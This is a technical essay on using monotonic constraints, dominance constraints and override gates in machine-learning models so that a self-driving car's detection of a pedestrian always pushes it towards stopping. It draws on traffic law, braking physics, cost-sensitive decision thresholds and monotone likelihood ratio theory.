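# Monotonic constraints for safety-critical decisions: making a pedestrian outweigh a green light

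## The stopping decision and the parts of a self-driving system

A monotonic constraint restricts a machine-learning model so that when one chosen input rises and the others stay fixed, the model's output can move in only one direction. It is most useful where one input represents a danger and other inputs give reasons to carry on regardless. For example, a self-driving car may approach a pedestrian crossing at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with a green light while a person is on the crossing in its path. The person is a reason to stop. The green light is a reason to drive on, and a second car close behind may be another, because its driver does not expect sudden braking. Modern driving systems learn from recorded driving how much weight to give each of these inputs, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the person will outweigh the reasons to drive on.

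### What the law asks of a driver with a green light

Under section 21451 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver facing a circular green light "shall proceed" but must yield to pedestrians lawfully within the intersection or an adjacent crosswalk. A driver facing a green arrow has the same duty. Under section 21950, a driver approaching a pedestrian in any crosswalk, marked or unmarked, must slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety.

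The word "lawfully" complicates this a little. A turning driver with a green light often meets pedestrians who also have a green light, while a driver going straight more often meets someone who entered on red, or who started in time and has not finished crossing. Someone who walked out on red may have no right of way, but the driver still owes due care to "any pedestrian within the roadway", a phrase that appears in both sections. The San Diego Police Department training bulletin *"Freedom to Walk Act" Updates to Vehicle Code* (2022) reprints two related provisions. Section 21954 requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles that are dangerously near, but drivers must still exercise due care. Section 21462 requires everyone to obey traffic signals except in certain cases, such as when they must disobey one to avoid a collision.

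So a driving system does not need to work out whether a pedestrian is in the right before taking them into account. But due care does not always require stopping, and sometimes a careful driver slows or steers around the pedestrian. Section 21950 also forbids pedestrians to step suddenly into the path of a car that is too close. A breach of that rule may matter a good deal when a court assigns blame, but the car still needs the same distance to stop.

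### From sensors to brakes

The classical way to build a driving system is as a line of separate modules, each of which hands its results to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, set out the usual order. At the crossing it works roughly like this:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw readings. The system combines them with a map to fix the car's own position.
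2. **Detection and tracking.** Software finds a person in each camera image, then links the detections from image to image, so that the system has one person with a position and a speed.
3. **Prediction.** Another module forecasts where that person will be over the next several seconds.
4. **Planning.** The planner chooses a path and a speed for the car. The choice to stop belongs here.
5. **Control.** The last module turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

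The later stages of a self-driving system can work well only if the earlier ones do. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets out what a planner would need from a detector. The camera takes 30 images a second. The detector may miss a given object in no more than one image in five, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. The component that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single image, so it does not lose a pedestrian whom the detector misses once. At 13.4 m/s the car covers about 45 centimetres between images, so a brief lapse matters little, but the car can travel metres during a run of missed detections.

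Mistakes also pass from one stage to the next. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names this as a main weakness of modular systems, because later stages amplify noise in perception. No planning rule about pedestrians can help with a pedestrian whom the detector never reported. But when the detector does report a person in the way, a modular system has an explicit record of it somewhere between detection and planning, and engineers can attach a requirement to that record.

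### One network in place of several

An end-to-end model replaces most of this line with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration commands or a planned path. Engineers train the whole network together, so errors in the final driving lead to adjustments in every part of it, including the parts that process images. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-phase training method. The network first learns to imitate human drivers, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for safe and smooth driving, with extra attention to rare situations. They point out that imitation reproduces human biases along with human skill, which is why the second phase exists.

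A vision-language-action model adds a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. Hu and colleagues write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* includes images, perhaps lidar, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". The vision-language model *F* condenses *x* into an internal representation. *H* converts that representation into an action *a*, which may be a series of points for the car to reach, a set of control values or a phrase of text. Some designs let this single system drive, while others use the language model for slower reasoning and leave the driving to a separate planner that can enforce physical limits.

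Merging the modules makes it harder to constrain the pedestrian's influence, because a pure end-to-end network may have no single number that means "person in the path". The information is presumably spread over many unlabelled internal values. To apply the constraint, a designer must first get the network to produce such a number, or keep a separate detector that does.

### What companies run in 2026

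Companies disagree about how much of the driving one network should handle. Tesla has gone furthest in public. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to controls with a single network and removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, argues that such a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). Wayve and Waabi are also developing end-to-end systems (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

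*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes how the industry used one model to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models and wants data "rather than brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant, which is an argument for learned weighting. But it also insists on a separate layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo describes this layer as itself AI-based, so it is not simply a list of hand-written rules, and the post gives no figures for how often it steps in. An earlier Waymo post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), explains that the checking is possible because the company's model, though trained end to end, also outputs explicit objects that a checker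 can inspect. Axios noted that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with Waymo's head start.

Nvidia supplies carmakers with two systems that run in parallel. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA says, an end-to-end stack does the core driving and a "classical safety stack" adds guardrails. Accounts of how the two interact differ. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an evaluator that hands over to the classical stack when confidence drops. According to Nikkei Business's Special report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026), an Nvidia director told an industry summit on 29 September 2026 that both stacks propose a path and an arbitration layer picks one. The accounts may concern different versions. The difference could matter at the crossing, because a network that is confidently wrong about the pedestrian would not trigger a handover that depends on low confidence.

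### Inputs, scores and thresholds

Underneath these designs, one can picture the stopping decision in a simple form. A model receives inputs, which are numbers that describe the situation, and combines them into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the car stops. Real planners output whole paths and speeds, and the yes-or-no version is a simplification, but it is enough to show how one input can outweigh another. Five inputs describe the crossing:

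- *p*, the pedestrian signal: the system's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a person is in the car's path
- *g*, which is 1 if the light is green and 0 if it is not
- *f*, which is 1 if another car follows closely and 0 if none does
- *v*, the car's speed in metres per second
- *d*, the free distance in metres between the car and the point where it must have stopped

Suppose that, at a fixed speed and distance, a model has learned to stop the car whenever the score *s* = 3*p* − 2*g* − 1.5*f* is above zero. Here *p* is the system's confidence that someone is in the path, *g* is 1 if the light is green and 0 otherwise, and *f* is 1 if a car is close behind and 0 otherwise. The weights are invented for illustration. If the system is 90% confident that someone is in the path, and there is no green light and no car behind, the score is 2.7 and the car stops. With a green light, the score falls to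 0.7 and the car still stops. With a green light and a car close behind, the score falls to −0.8 and the car drives on. Even if the system were certain that someone was in the path, the score would be −0.5 and the car would not stop.

Lowering the threshold to −1 makes the car stop in this case too, but it also makes the car brake for more shadows and signposts. With a green light and nobody behind, it now brakes once *p* passes about 0.33 instead of 0.67.

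### How hard the car has to brake

Speed and distance enter through one quantity, the required deceleration: the constant braking that brings the car to rest just before the obstacle. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *a* from speed *v* stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Setting that distance equal to *d* and solving for *a* gives

*a* = *v*² / (2*d*)

The table applies this to a car at 13.4 m/s. The last column includes a half-second delay in the system or the brakes, during which the car travels another 6.7 metres.

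| Free distance | Required deceleration | After a half-second delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | 3.0 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 15 m | 6.0 m/s² | 10.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 9.0 m/s² | 27 m/s² |

A deceleration of 9 m/s² is near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, so a car that could just stop within 15 metres by braking hard cannot stop in time if it brakes half a second later.

For a comfortable stop at 60 km/h, Gauerhof and colleagues wanted the decision made at least 50 metres from the crossing. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 2.8 m/s². They also called roughly 20 km/h per second, or 5.6 m/s², a comfortable braking rate, but at that rate the car would stop in 25 metres. The two figures are consistent only if the car travels the other 25 metres, which takes about 1.5 seconds, before it starts to brake. The lower rate is the safer guide to comfort, and at 30 mph it implies deciding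 about 32 metres from the crossing.

"Stopping" can therefore mean different things. Slowing reduces speed while the car keeps moving, and it causes little disruption when it starts early. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from 60 metres brings the car down to 7.7 m/s by the 30-metre mark, and a full stop from there needs only 1 m/s². An ordinary stop brings the car to rest at a rate that passengers and following drivers can cope with. Emergency braking uses most of the tyres' grip and makes the car behind a real danger, though that car hardly matters when the stop begins at 30 metres. At even shorter distances, the car cannot stop in time. Braking at 9 m/s² from 5 metres still means it reaches the person at about 9.5 m/s instead of 13.4 m/s. A system that could choose only between "stop" and "go" would miss the benefit of braking when it cannot stop.

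### The question

The system could learn the weight of *p* from training data, along with all the other weights. In some situations, such as when another car is close behind, a higher *p* might then even count in favour of driving on. A monotonic constraint rules that out, but it doesn't guarantee that the car stops for a pedestrian. The invented score above already meets the constraint, since its weight on *p* is positive everywhere, and the car still drove through the crossing. A veto is stronger because it makes the car brake above some level of *p*, whatever *g* and *f* are. Gauerhof and colleagues start from a requirement that is a veto, "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing" (Ego being the self-driving car). They mention a possible second requirement, that the car should not stop unnecessarily, and set it aside. The choice between an unconstrained weight, a monotonic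 constraint and a veto has to take both requirements into account.

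## What a monotonic constraint guarantees and what an override adds

A monotonic constraint is a condition on pairs of inputs. Take any scene at the crossing, and let *r* stand for everything the model receives apart from the pedestrian signal *p*: the light, the car behind, the speed, the distance and so on. Now imagine a second scene that is identical except that *p* is higher. The model's score for stopping, *s*, is monotonic in *p* if the second scene never scores lower than the first:

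*s*(*p*′, *r*) ≥ *s*(*p*, *r*) whenever *p*′ ≥ *p*, for every *r*

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, state the condition this way and give an equivalent in terms of slopes. If the score changes smoothly, one can ask how fast it changes when *p* rises slightly and *r* stays fixed. That rate is the partial derivative ∂*s*/∂*p*, and the constraint requires

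∂*s*/∂*p* ≥ 0 for every *p* and *r*

The two versions agree because the change in score between *p* and *p*′ is the sum of all the small changes on the way, and if none of those is negative, the sum cannot be negative. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) adds the condition that the permitted inputs must form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If a detector reported only values below 0.4 or above 0.6, for example, the score could rise within each range but drop between them. Comparing pairs would reveal this drop, but checking slopes would not. Comparing pairs also works for the final decision, which jumps from "drive" to "stop" and has no useful slope.

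The constraint here applies only to *p*. The model may use the other inputs in whatever way fits the training data, so this is partial monotonicity. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), Sill built fully monotonic neural networks in 1997, and Daniels and Velikova extended that work to the partial case in 2010.

The condition applies regardless of how often a scene occurs, so, as Wang and Gupta point out, there is no question of whether a model that satisfies it will carry the good behaviour over from training data to new data. Monotonicity also reduces the number of test runs needed. If a monotonic system stops at *p* = 0.6 in some scene, it must stop at every higher *p* in that scene, so a tester can skip those runs. Alavi and colleagues use the same property on a much larger scale, for systems in which every variable is monotonic.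 They prove safety by checking the boundaries of a limited number of regions instead of sampling everywhere, and they certified a simulated traffic network with 1,000 variables this way.

### What "all else equal" leaves out

The guarantee holds only if *r* stays fixed, but real scenes seldom differ in only one input. When someone steps off the kerb, the pedestrian signal *p* rises, but the free distance *d* also shrinks, because the car now has to stop before reaching that person. Suppose a model has learned to favour driving on when the free distance is short, perhaps because the human drivers it imitates rarely braked once they were very close. Each metre of free distance adds 0.1 to its score for stopping, and *p* has a weight of 3. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the score gains 2.4. If *d* falls from 60 metres to 10, the score loses 5. The net change is a fall of 2.6, so the car is less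 likely to stop when the pedestrian appears, even though the model satisfies the constraint on *p*.

The remedy is to constrain *d* as well, so that a shorter distance can never lower the score for stopping. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) defines monotonicity for a whole list of inputs. The guarantee then covers any change in which each listed input either moves in the dangerous direction or stays the same. But someone has to choose the right inputs, which Wang and Gupta name as a limit of the method.

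Averages can mislead for a similar reason. The invented figures below show how often a monotonic system stops.

| | No pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light not green | 80% | 90% |
| Light green | 5% | 20% |
| All scenes together | 57.5% | 34% |

A pedestrian makes the car more likely to stop, whatever the light shows. Yet the car stops less often overall in scenes with a pedestrian, because the light is green in 80% of those scenes and only 30% of the others. This is Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta construct an example in which, for a given bar exam result, an admissions score never falls as a student's poverty rises, but the poorer of two groups still scores 1.2 points lower on average.

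They also prove a limit on such reversals. In the table, the light is not green in 70% of scenes without a pedestrian and 20% of scenes with one, a ratio of 3.5. The overall stopping rate without a pedestrian can therefore be at most 3.5 times the rate with one, and here it is 1.7 times. Because such reversals can occur, a fleet's overall stopping rates cannot show whether its software is monotonic, and testing for that requires comparing scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present.

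A designer also cannot place the constraint on the camera image itself, where it might catch the detector's mistakes, because no single pixel value means "more pedestrian". Wang and Gupta note that their method does not apply directly to inputs without a natural order, such as photographs.

### Duties that other reasons can outweigh

Wang and Gupta wrote about scores for credit, admissions and school funding. They argue that some moral rules forbid counting a certain fact against a person, and that a monotonic constraint can build such a rule into a model. They call the approach deontological, meaning that it concerns duties and not only outcomes.

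In one experiment, Wang and Gupta trained models on 19,064 of 27,234 law students to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. A neural network sometimes rated students with better results lower. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, for example, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. A model made of decision trees had the same fault. They then trained an additive model, which draws one curve for each input and adds the results, and required that neither curve ever fall, so better results could not lower a student's rating. Its test accuracy was 94.97%, against 94.89% for both the neural network and the same additive model without constraints.

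That comparison can't show that the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. In the data, 94.86% of students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been about as accurate as any of these. The experiment does show that ordinary training can get the direction wrong even with only two inputs and 19,000 examples.

Wang and Gupta also tested monotonic constraints on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users. An unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on their payments than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were three or more months behind, and a few odd cases were apparently enough to reverse the trend. A pedestrian in front of a car with a green light is presumably rare in driving data too. When they constrained six repayment inputs in a model with 24 inputs, test accuracy fell from 82.02%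 to 80.86%. They attributed this to chance because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. But the drop amounts to about 70 extra mistakes in a test set of roughly 6,000 people, so the constraints may have caused a small loss of accuracy.

The duties they have in mind are what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which always count but can be outweighed. According to the entry on deontological ethics in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), some deontologists hold that certain constraints are absolute, while others think a constraint always matters but may give way, especially when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. A monotonic constraint on *p* fits the second view, because the pedestrian always counts towards stopping but the green light can still outweigh the pedestrian. Gauerhof and colleagues start from the absolute rule that the car shall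 stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and a system needs an override to follow it.

### Four requirements, from weak to strong

There are useful requirements between these two, and a slightly larger invented score helps to separate them. The car stops if

*z* = −1 + 3*p* − 4*g* − 2*f*

is above 0, with *g* and *f* standing for the green light and the following car as before. The table lists four requirements and the weight on *p* that each would need, with the rest of the formula unchanged.

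| Requirement | What it demands | Weight on *p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction | A higher *p* never lowers the score | 0 or more |
| Minimum effect | Raising *p* from 0 to 1 adds at least a set amount, here 2 | 2 or more |
| Dominance | *p* can move the score at least as far as any other single input | 4 or more |
| Override | A certain pedestrian stops the car whatever *g* and *f* are | More than 7 |

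The weight of 3 meets the first two requirements and fails the others. When a pedestrian is certainly present and the light is green, *z* is −1 + 3 − 4 = −2, so the car drives on.

A monotonic constraint guarantees that raising an input never moves the score in the wrong direction. It allows a weight of zero, so a model that ignores pedestrians altogether satisfies it. Wang and Gupta mention a strict version, in which the score must rise with the input, but an arbitrarily small rise is enough.

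A **minimum effect** closes the gap left by constraining direction alone. This gap matters in practice. *PenDer* (Gupta et al., 2021) compared two ways of training models to follow a required shape. On three real datasets, both methods followed the shape about equally well, but one method's predictions responded better to the inputs that were supposed to matter. A test of direction alone would have missed this difference.

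**Dominance** compares the effects of two inputs on the score. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) defines several forms of it. The simplest, monotonic dominance, requires the score to rise at least as steeply with the more important input as with the less important one, at every point. This depends on the units. If a model's score rises by 2 for every metre per second of speed, it rises by only about 0.56 for every kilometre per hour. A weight of 1 on *p* therefore dominates speed measured in kilometres per hour but not in metres per second, although the car behaves identically. Range dominance avoids the problem by comparing how far the score moves when each input travels its full range. Both forms assume that raising either input raises the score, so a designer would replace "green" with "not green" before applying them at the crossing.

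Gupta and colleagues tested dominance on sales forecasts for 811 products, where they required recent weeks to count for more than distant ones. Monotonic constraints reduced the error on new data, and dominance reduced it further. In another test, they predicted how often people had installed an app, training on one category of apps and testing on the rest. The error was 1.279 without constraints, 1.276 with monotonicity and 1.250 with dominance added. They had tried several dominance constraints and reported the best, which biases the last figure in dominance's favor, and the advantage disappeared when the training and test apps came from the same mix of categories.

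Chen and Ye call the version based on slopes strong pairwise monotonicity, and they give an example of a violation that could not be detected from the data. A model predicts the risk of default from the number of payments over 60 days late and the number 30 to 59 days late. It fits its training data perfectly, but nobody in that data has one of each. It gives such a person a risk of 0.5, but gives someone with two payments over 60 days late a risk of 0.4. A borrower with one of each could therefore improve their credit score by delaying the less overdue payment for another month.

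Dominance does not guarantee that the car stops. With a weight of 4.5, *p* dominates both the green light and the following car, yet a pedestrian detected with certainty at a green light gives *z* = −1 + 4.5 − 4 = −0.5. To make the car stop, the pedestrian term has to outweigh the light and also offset the constant −1, which represents the model's general tendency to keep driving. If a car is following, *z* falls to −2.5.

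### Why a very large weight is a poor override

An **override** requires the score to be above 0 once *p* reaches some level, for every possible *r*. If that level is *p* = 1, the worst case is a green light with a car close behind. The weight *w* must then satisfy −1 + *w* − 4 − 2 > 0, which means *w* > 7.

A weight of 7.5 is enough, but it also changes every other scene. On a road with no light and no follower, *z* is now −1 + 7.5*p*, so the car stops whenever *p* is above 0.13, compared with 0.33 under the original weight. Like a lower threshold, the larger weight makes the car brake for more shadows and signposts. In the scene it was meant to fix, the car still stops only when *p* is above 0.93.

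A separate gate works better. The car stops if *p* is above a threshold, say 0.6, or if the learned score *z* is above 0. The table shows how high *p* must be for the car to stop under each design.

| Scene | Weight 3 | Weight 7.5 | Weight 3 with a gate at 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No light, no follower | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Follower only | never | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Green light only | never | 0.67 | 0.60 |
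| Green light and follower | never | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The gate changes nothing on the empty road, because the learned score already stops the car there at a lower *p* than the gate would. The gate can add stops but never cancel one. Some of the added stops will be false, and the best threshold depends on how bad a false stop is compared with a collision. The checking layers that Waymo and Nvidia place over their learned planners do a broader version of this job.

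A designer could instead change the constant along with the weight. With a weight of 22.5 and a constant of −7.5, the car would stop above 0.33 on the empty road and above 0.6 with a green light and a follower, which comes close to matching the gate. But the constant affects every decision the model makes. Suppose the full score also adds 2 when a lorry blocks the road. With the old constant, the lorry alone brings the score to 1 and the car stops, but with the new one the score is −5.5 and the car drives into the lorry. The designer would have to adjust every other weight as well, whereas the gate leaves the learned model unchanged.

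The monotonic constraint is still necessary when there is a gate. Below the gate's threshold, the learned score determines whether the car stops, and if the score isn't monotonic, the car might stop at *p* = 0.3, drive on at 0.5 and stop again above 0.6. Using both prevents this, because raising *p* can trigger either stopping condition but never switch one off.

### Non-compensatory weights and lexicographic order

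Psychologists who study decisions call a set of weights non-compensatory if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 7.5, 4 and 2. No combination of lesser reasons can then outweigh a greater one. The weights 4, 3 and 2 in the original score are compensatory, since 3 and 2 together exceed 4.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) connects non-compensatory weights to a simple rule called Take The Best. The rule predicts which of two options ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two American cities has more homelessness. It checks yes-or-no clues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that differs between the options. The most reliable clue in the data was rent control. Los Angeles had it and Chicago did not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. It also picks New York over Chicago for the same reason,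 but that prediction is wrong. This kind of ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words by the first letter that differs. Martignon and Hoffrage proved in 2002 that Take The Best performs exactly like a linear model with non-compensatory weights in the same order.

The theorem is about ranking two options, but stopping a car also involves a threshold. With a weight of 6.5 on *p*, the weights at the crossing are already non-compensatory. A scene with a pedestrian who is certainly present, a green light and a follower scores −0.5, above the −1 of an empty road, so the model correctly ranks it as the stronger case for stopping. The car still doesn't stop, because a weight above 6 is enough for the ranking, but the constant raises the weight needed for stopping to above 7.

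The theorem also assumes yes-or-no clues, but *p* is a matter of degree. At *p* = 0.5, a weight of 7.5 contributes only 3.75, which a green light alone outweighs. A strict lexicographic order on the raw value of *p* has the opposite problem, because it would rank a scene with *p* = 0.02 above one with *p* = 0.01 regardless of the other clues. The gate avoids both problems by first turning *p* into a yes-or-no clue. If the answer is yes, the car stops. Otherwise, the decision depends on the learned score, which can still stop the car for a red light or a lorry.

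Training may not produce non-compensatory weights. Gigerenzer and colleagues studied 20 prediction problems, on subjects such as house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates, and report such weights in only 4. Take The Best still predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues, because regression fitted too many chance patterns in the training data. Relying on one reason can therefore reduce accuracy less than expected. However, none of the 20 problems involved driving, and they counted all mistakes equally, whereas missing a pedestrian is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

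A designer can also build an override without choosing a weight. *Bounded Morality* (2026) represents rule-based ethics by giving every plan that breaks a rule a value of minus infinity and scoring the remaining plans in the usual way, so no finite advantage can make a forbidden plan outrank an allowed one. This works as long as at least one plan is allowed. If the car is already too close to stop and the rule forbids entering an occupied crossing, every plan scores minus infinity, and full braking ranks no higher than driving on, even though braking would slow the impact. The rule "brake as hard as necessary" still gives the right answer here, so it is safer to state the override as an action than as an outcome.

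### When the pedestrian signal is itself unreliable

So far *p* has counted equally in every scene, but a value of 0.9 from a clean camera deserves more confidence than the same value from a dirty one. Gupta and colleagues discuss constraints for pairs of inputs in which one is a measurement and the other indicates how far to trust it. Their example is a web link's click rate, which is more informative when the link has been viewed more often. They take two versions from earlier work by Cotter and colleagues. Under the Edgeworth constraint, the measurement's effect on the score must never shrink as trust rises. Under the trapezoid constraint, the range of possible scores must widen at both ends as trust rises, so that a high measurement counts more strongly for the outcome and a low one more strongly against it.

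Suppose *q* measures image quality from 0 to 1. Here are two ways to replace the term 3*p* in the score:

- 3*pq*
- 1.5 + 3*q*(*p* − 0.5)

Both formulas equal 3*p* when the image is perfect, and both satisfy the Edgeworth, trapezoid and monotonicity constraints on *p*. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and the road is otherwise empty. With the first formula, a *p* of 0.9 gives a total of −0.19, and the car drives on towards a probable pedestrian. With the second, even a *p* of 0 gives 0.05, and the car stops because the image is too poor to rule out a pedestrian. A trust constraint therefore limits how much *p* can change the total when the image is poor, but it doesn't determine whether the car should respond to a poor image by driving on or by stopping.

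## When a pedestrian should always push towards stopping

It only makes sense to constrain the pedestrian signal if a higher signal really is a reason to stop in every scene. To see when that is so, compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *P* be the probability that a person is in the car's path. The detector's confidence *p* is an estimate of *P*, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose that hitting a person costs *h* and a false stop costs *k*. Driving on then has an expected cost of *P* × *h*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *k*. The car should stop when

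*P* × *h* > (1 − *P*) × *k*, which is the same as *P* > *k* / (*h* + *k*)

If a hit is 1,000 times worse than a false stop, the threshold for stopping is a 1/1,001 chance that a pedestrian is in the road, or about 0.1%. The car should then stop even when it is 99% sure that the road is clear. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this kind of threshold for any yes-or-no classification and gives the example of a bank that rightly refuses a large card payment although it is probably legitimate.

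The formula assigns no harm to stopping when somebody is there, but such a stop still delays the passengers and surprises the driver behind. Elkan finds a similar mistake in a German credit dataset, whose costs penalise a bank for refusing a good customer but not a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. If a stop does harm *k* whether or not anyone is there, the car should stop when *P* > *k*/*h*. At 1,000 to 1, this raises the threshold only from 0.0999% to 0.1%, but the correction becomes important when stopping is itself dangerous.

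Raising *P* increases the expected harm of driving on but not of stopping, so it can turn "drive" into "stop" but never the reverse. Other signals change the threshold or *P* itself. For example, a car close behind might make stopping ten times as harmful, which raises the threshold from 0.1% to 1%, but it can't make a higher *P* a reason to drive on.

The direction also doesn't depend on the exact value of *h*. The ratio of 1,000 is only illustrative. An engineer who prefers 100,000 would set the threshold at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, but would still agree on the direction. That is a good reason to build the direction into the model and leave the threshold open to argument.

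As *h* becomes very large, the threshold falls towards zero in every scene, so the other signals matter less and less and the rule approaches an override. An infinite *h* would mean that the car never moves, because no sensor can bring *P* down to exactly zero. A practical override stops the car when *P* exceeds a fixed level, such as 5%. This agrees with the expected costs as long as stopping is never more than 5% as bad as hitting someone.

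### The light as evidence

So far the green light has been a reason to drive on. It is also evidence about whether anyone is there, because fewer people cross when cars have a green light. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses it in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given camera reading occurs when a person is in the path than when nobody is. Suppose a person is in the path on 1 in 10,000 approaches with a green light and on 1 in 500 with a red light. With a green light, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. A strong reading, with a ratio of 1,000, raises them to 1,000 to 9,999, or a probability of about 9%. The other probabilities come from the same calculation.

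| Camera reading | Light green | Light red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong (ratio 1,000) | 9% | 67% |
| Weak (ratio 5) | 0.05% | 1% |

With a threshold of 0.1%, the car stops for the strong reading whatever the light shows, but it stops for the weak reading only on red. (A car facing a red light has to stop anyway, so in practice the difference matters mostly for a car that has stopped and wants to turn right on red.)

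The strongest argument for learned weighting is that context changes how likely a weak reading is to come from a real person. With a green light, only about one in 2,000 does. Stopping for all of them would mean 2,000 stops to avoid one hit, and if a hit counts as 1,000 times as bad as a stop, those stops would do twice as much harm as they prevented. The green light lowers the probability that a faint shape is a person, not the weight given to a pedestrian's life. Many other clues, such as a ball in the road or a bus at its stop, also change that probability, and training on millions of approaches can probably estimate their weights better than an engineer can set them by hand.

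A monotonic constraint on *p* leaves all of this intact, while an override removes some of it, though perhaps not much. In this example, the light changes the decision only for readings with a ratio between about 0.5 and 10. Above 10, the car stops even on green, and a detector that sees an adult in good light should produce a ratio far above that. Below 0.5, as with a clear view of an empty crossing, the chance of a person is low enough for the car to drive on even when the light is red.

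The calculation can go wrong if it counts the light twice. A network that sees the whole scene may already have used the light when it produced *p*. A reading with a ratio of 100 gives a probability of 1% on green, so the car should stop. If the planner then discounts that probability again because the light is green, the probability falls to 0.05% and the car drives on.

Training data can distort *p* as well. Elkan derives how a probability should change when the share of positive cases changes, provided that the cases themselves look the same. Suppose engineers include a pedestrian in half of the training scenes because pedestrians are rare in ordinary driving. A *p* of 0.6 from that model corresponds to a probability of about 0.015% at a real green light, so a gate at 0.6 would stop the car at a lower probability than the 0.1% threshold. But if *p* were a true probability, the same gate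 would make sense only if stopping were 60% as bad as hitting someone. Designers therefore need to know how *p* relates to the true probability before they choose a gate's level.

### When the best decision is monotonic

A real car can brake by different amounts, and it has a detector reading instead of *P*. The best braking level still never falls as the reading rises, as long as two conditions hold.

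One condition concerns the evidence. As the reading *x* rises, it must become relatively more common in scenes with a person than in scenes without one. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood ratio:

*f*(*x* | person) / *f*(*x* | no person) never falls as *x* rises

Here *f* is how often the reading occurs in each kind of scene. Milgrom proved that a higher reading is stronger evidence for every possible prior exactly when this ratio strictly rises. Because the result holds for every prior, it covers both red and green lights.

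Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, studied monotone rules, which choose one action below a cut-off reading and another above it. They showed that, under suitable conditions on the losses from wrong decisions, for any rule, some monotone rule does at least as well. *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications* (1976) constructs, for any non-monotone rule, a monotone one that is strictly better for a whole family of loss functions. A designer who knows only the general shape of the loss function can therefore reject non-monotone rules.

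The evidence condition can fail. In an example of Milgrom's, a firm's profit is a worker's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus a lucky bonus of either 0 or 1. A profit of 1.0 is then evidence of less effort than a profit of 0.1, because a firm can only reach 1.0 with the bonus and no effort, and 0.1 with no bonus and an effort of 0.1.

Posters might cause a similar fault in a detector. Suppose a life-size photograph on a bus shelter often gives readings above 0.95, while real people in the rain mostly give readings around 0.8. A reading of 0.97 could then be weaker evidence of a person than 0.8, and a model with learned weighting would be right to lower its score. The remedy is to re-rank the readings by their likelihood ratios and constrain the re-ranked number. Milgrom's results imply that this is always possible when the only question is whether a person is there. But the correct ranking may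 differ on a street with no posters.

The other condition concerns the costs. If braking harder is worthwhile when nobody is there, it must also be worthwhile when somebody is. Economists call this single crossing. For a harder braking level *b*′, a gentler level *b* and the value *u* of each outcome, it says that

*u*(*b*′, no person) ≥ *u*(*b*, no person) implies *u*(*b*′, person) ≥ *u*(*b*, person)

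and the same with > in place of ≥. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) notes that single crossing restricts the sign of the gain and not its size, so nobody has to put a price on a life to check it.

Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, restates a theorem that Athey proved in 2002. If both conditions hold, the best action *b*\* never falls as the signal rises:

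*x*′ > *x* implies *b*\*(*x*′) ≥ *b*\*(*x*)

This is an example of monotone comparative statics, the study of when a best choice moves in only one direction. Athey also showed that neither condition is enough on its own. If the evidence condition fails, for example, there is some set of costs that satisfies single crossing and still makes the best action fall as the signal rises. Bhatt adds that Quah and Strulovici later found a weaker cost condition that is enough when the available actions stay the same.

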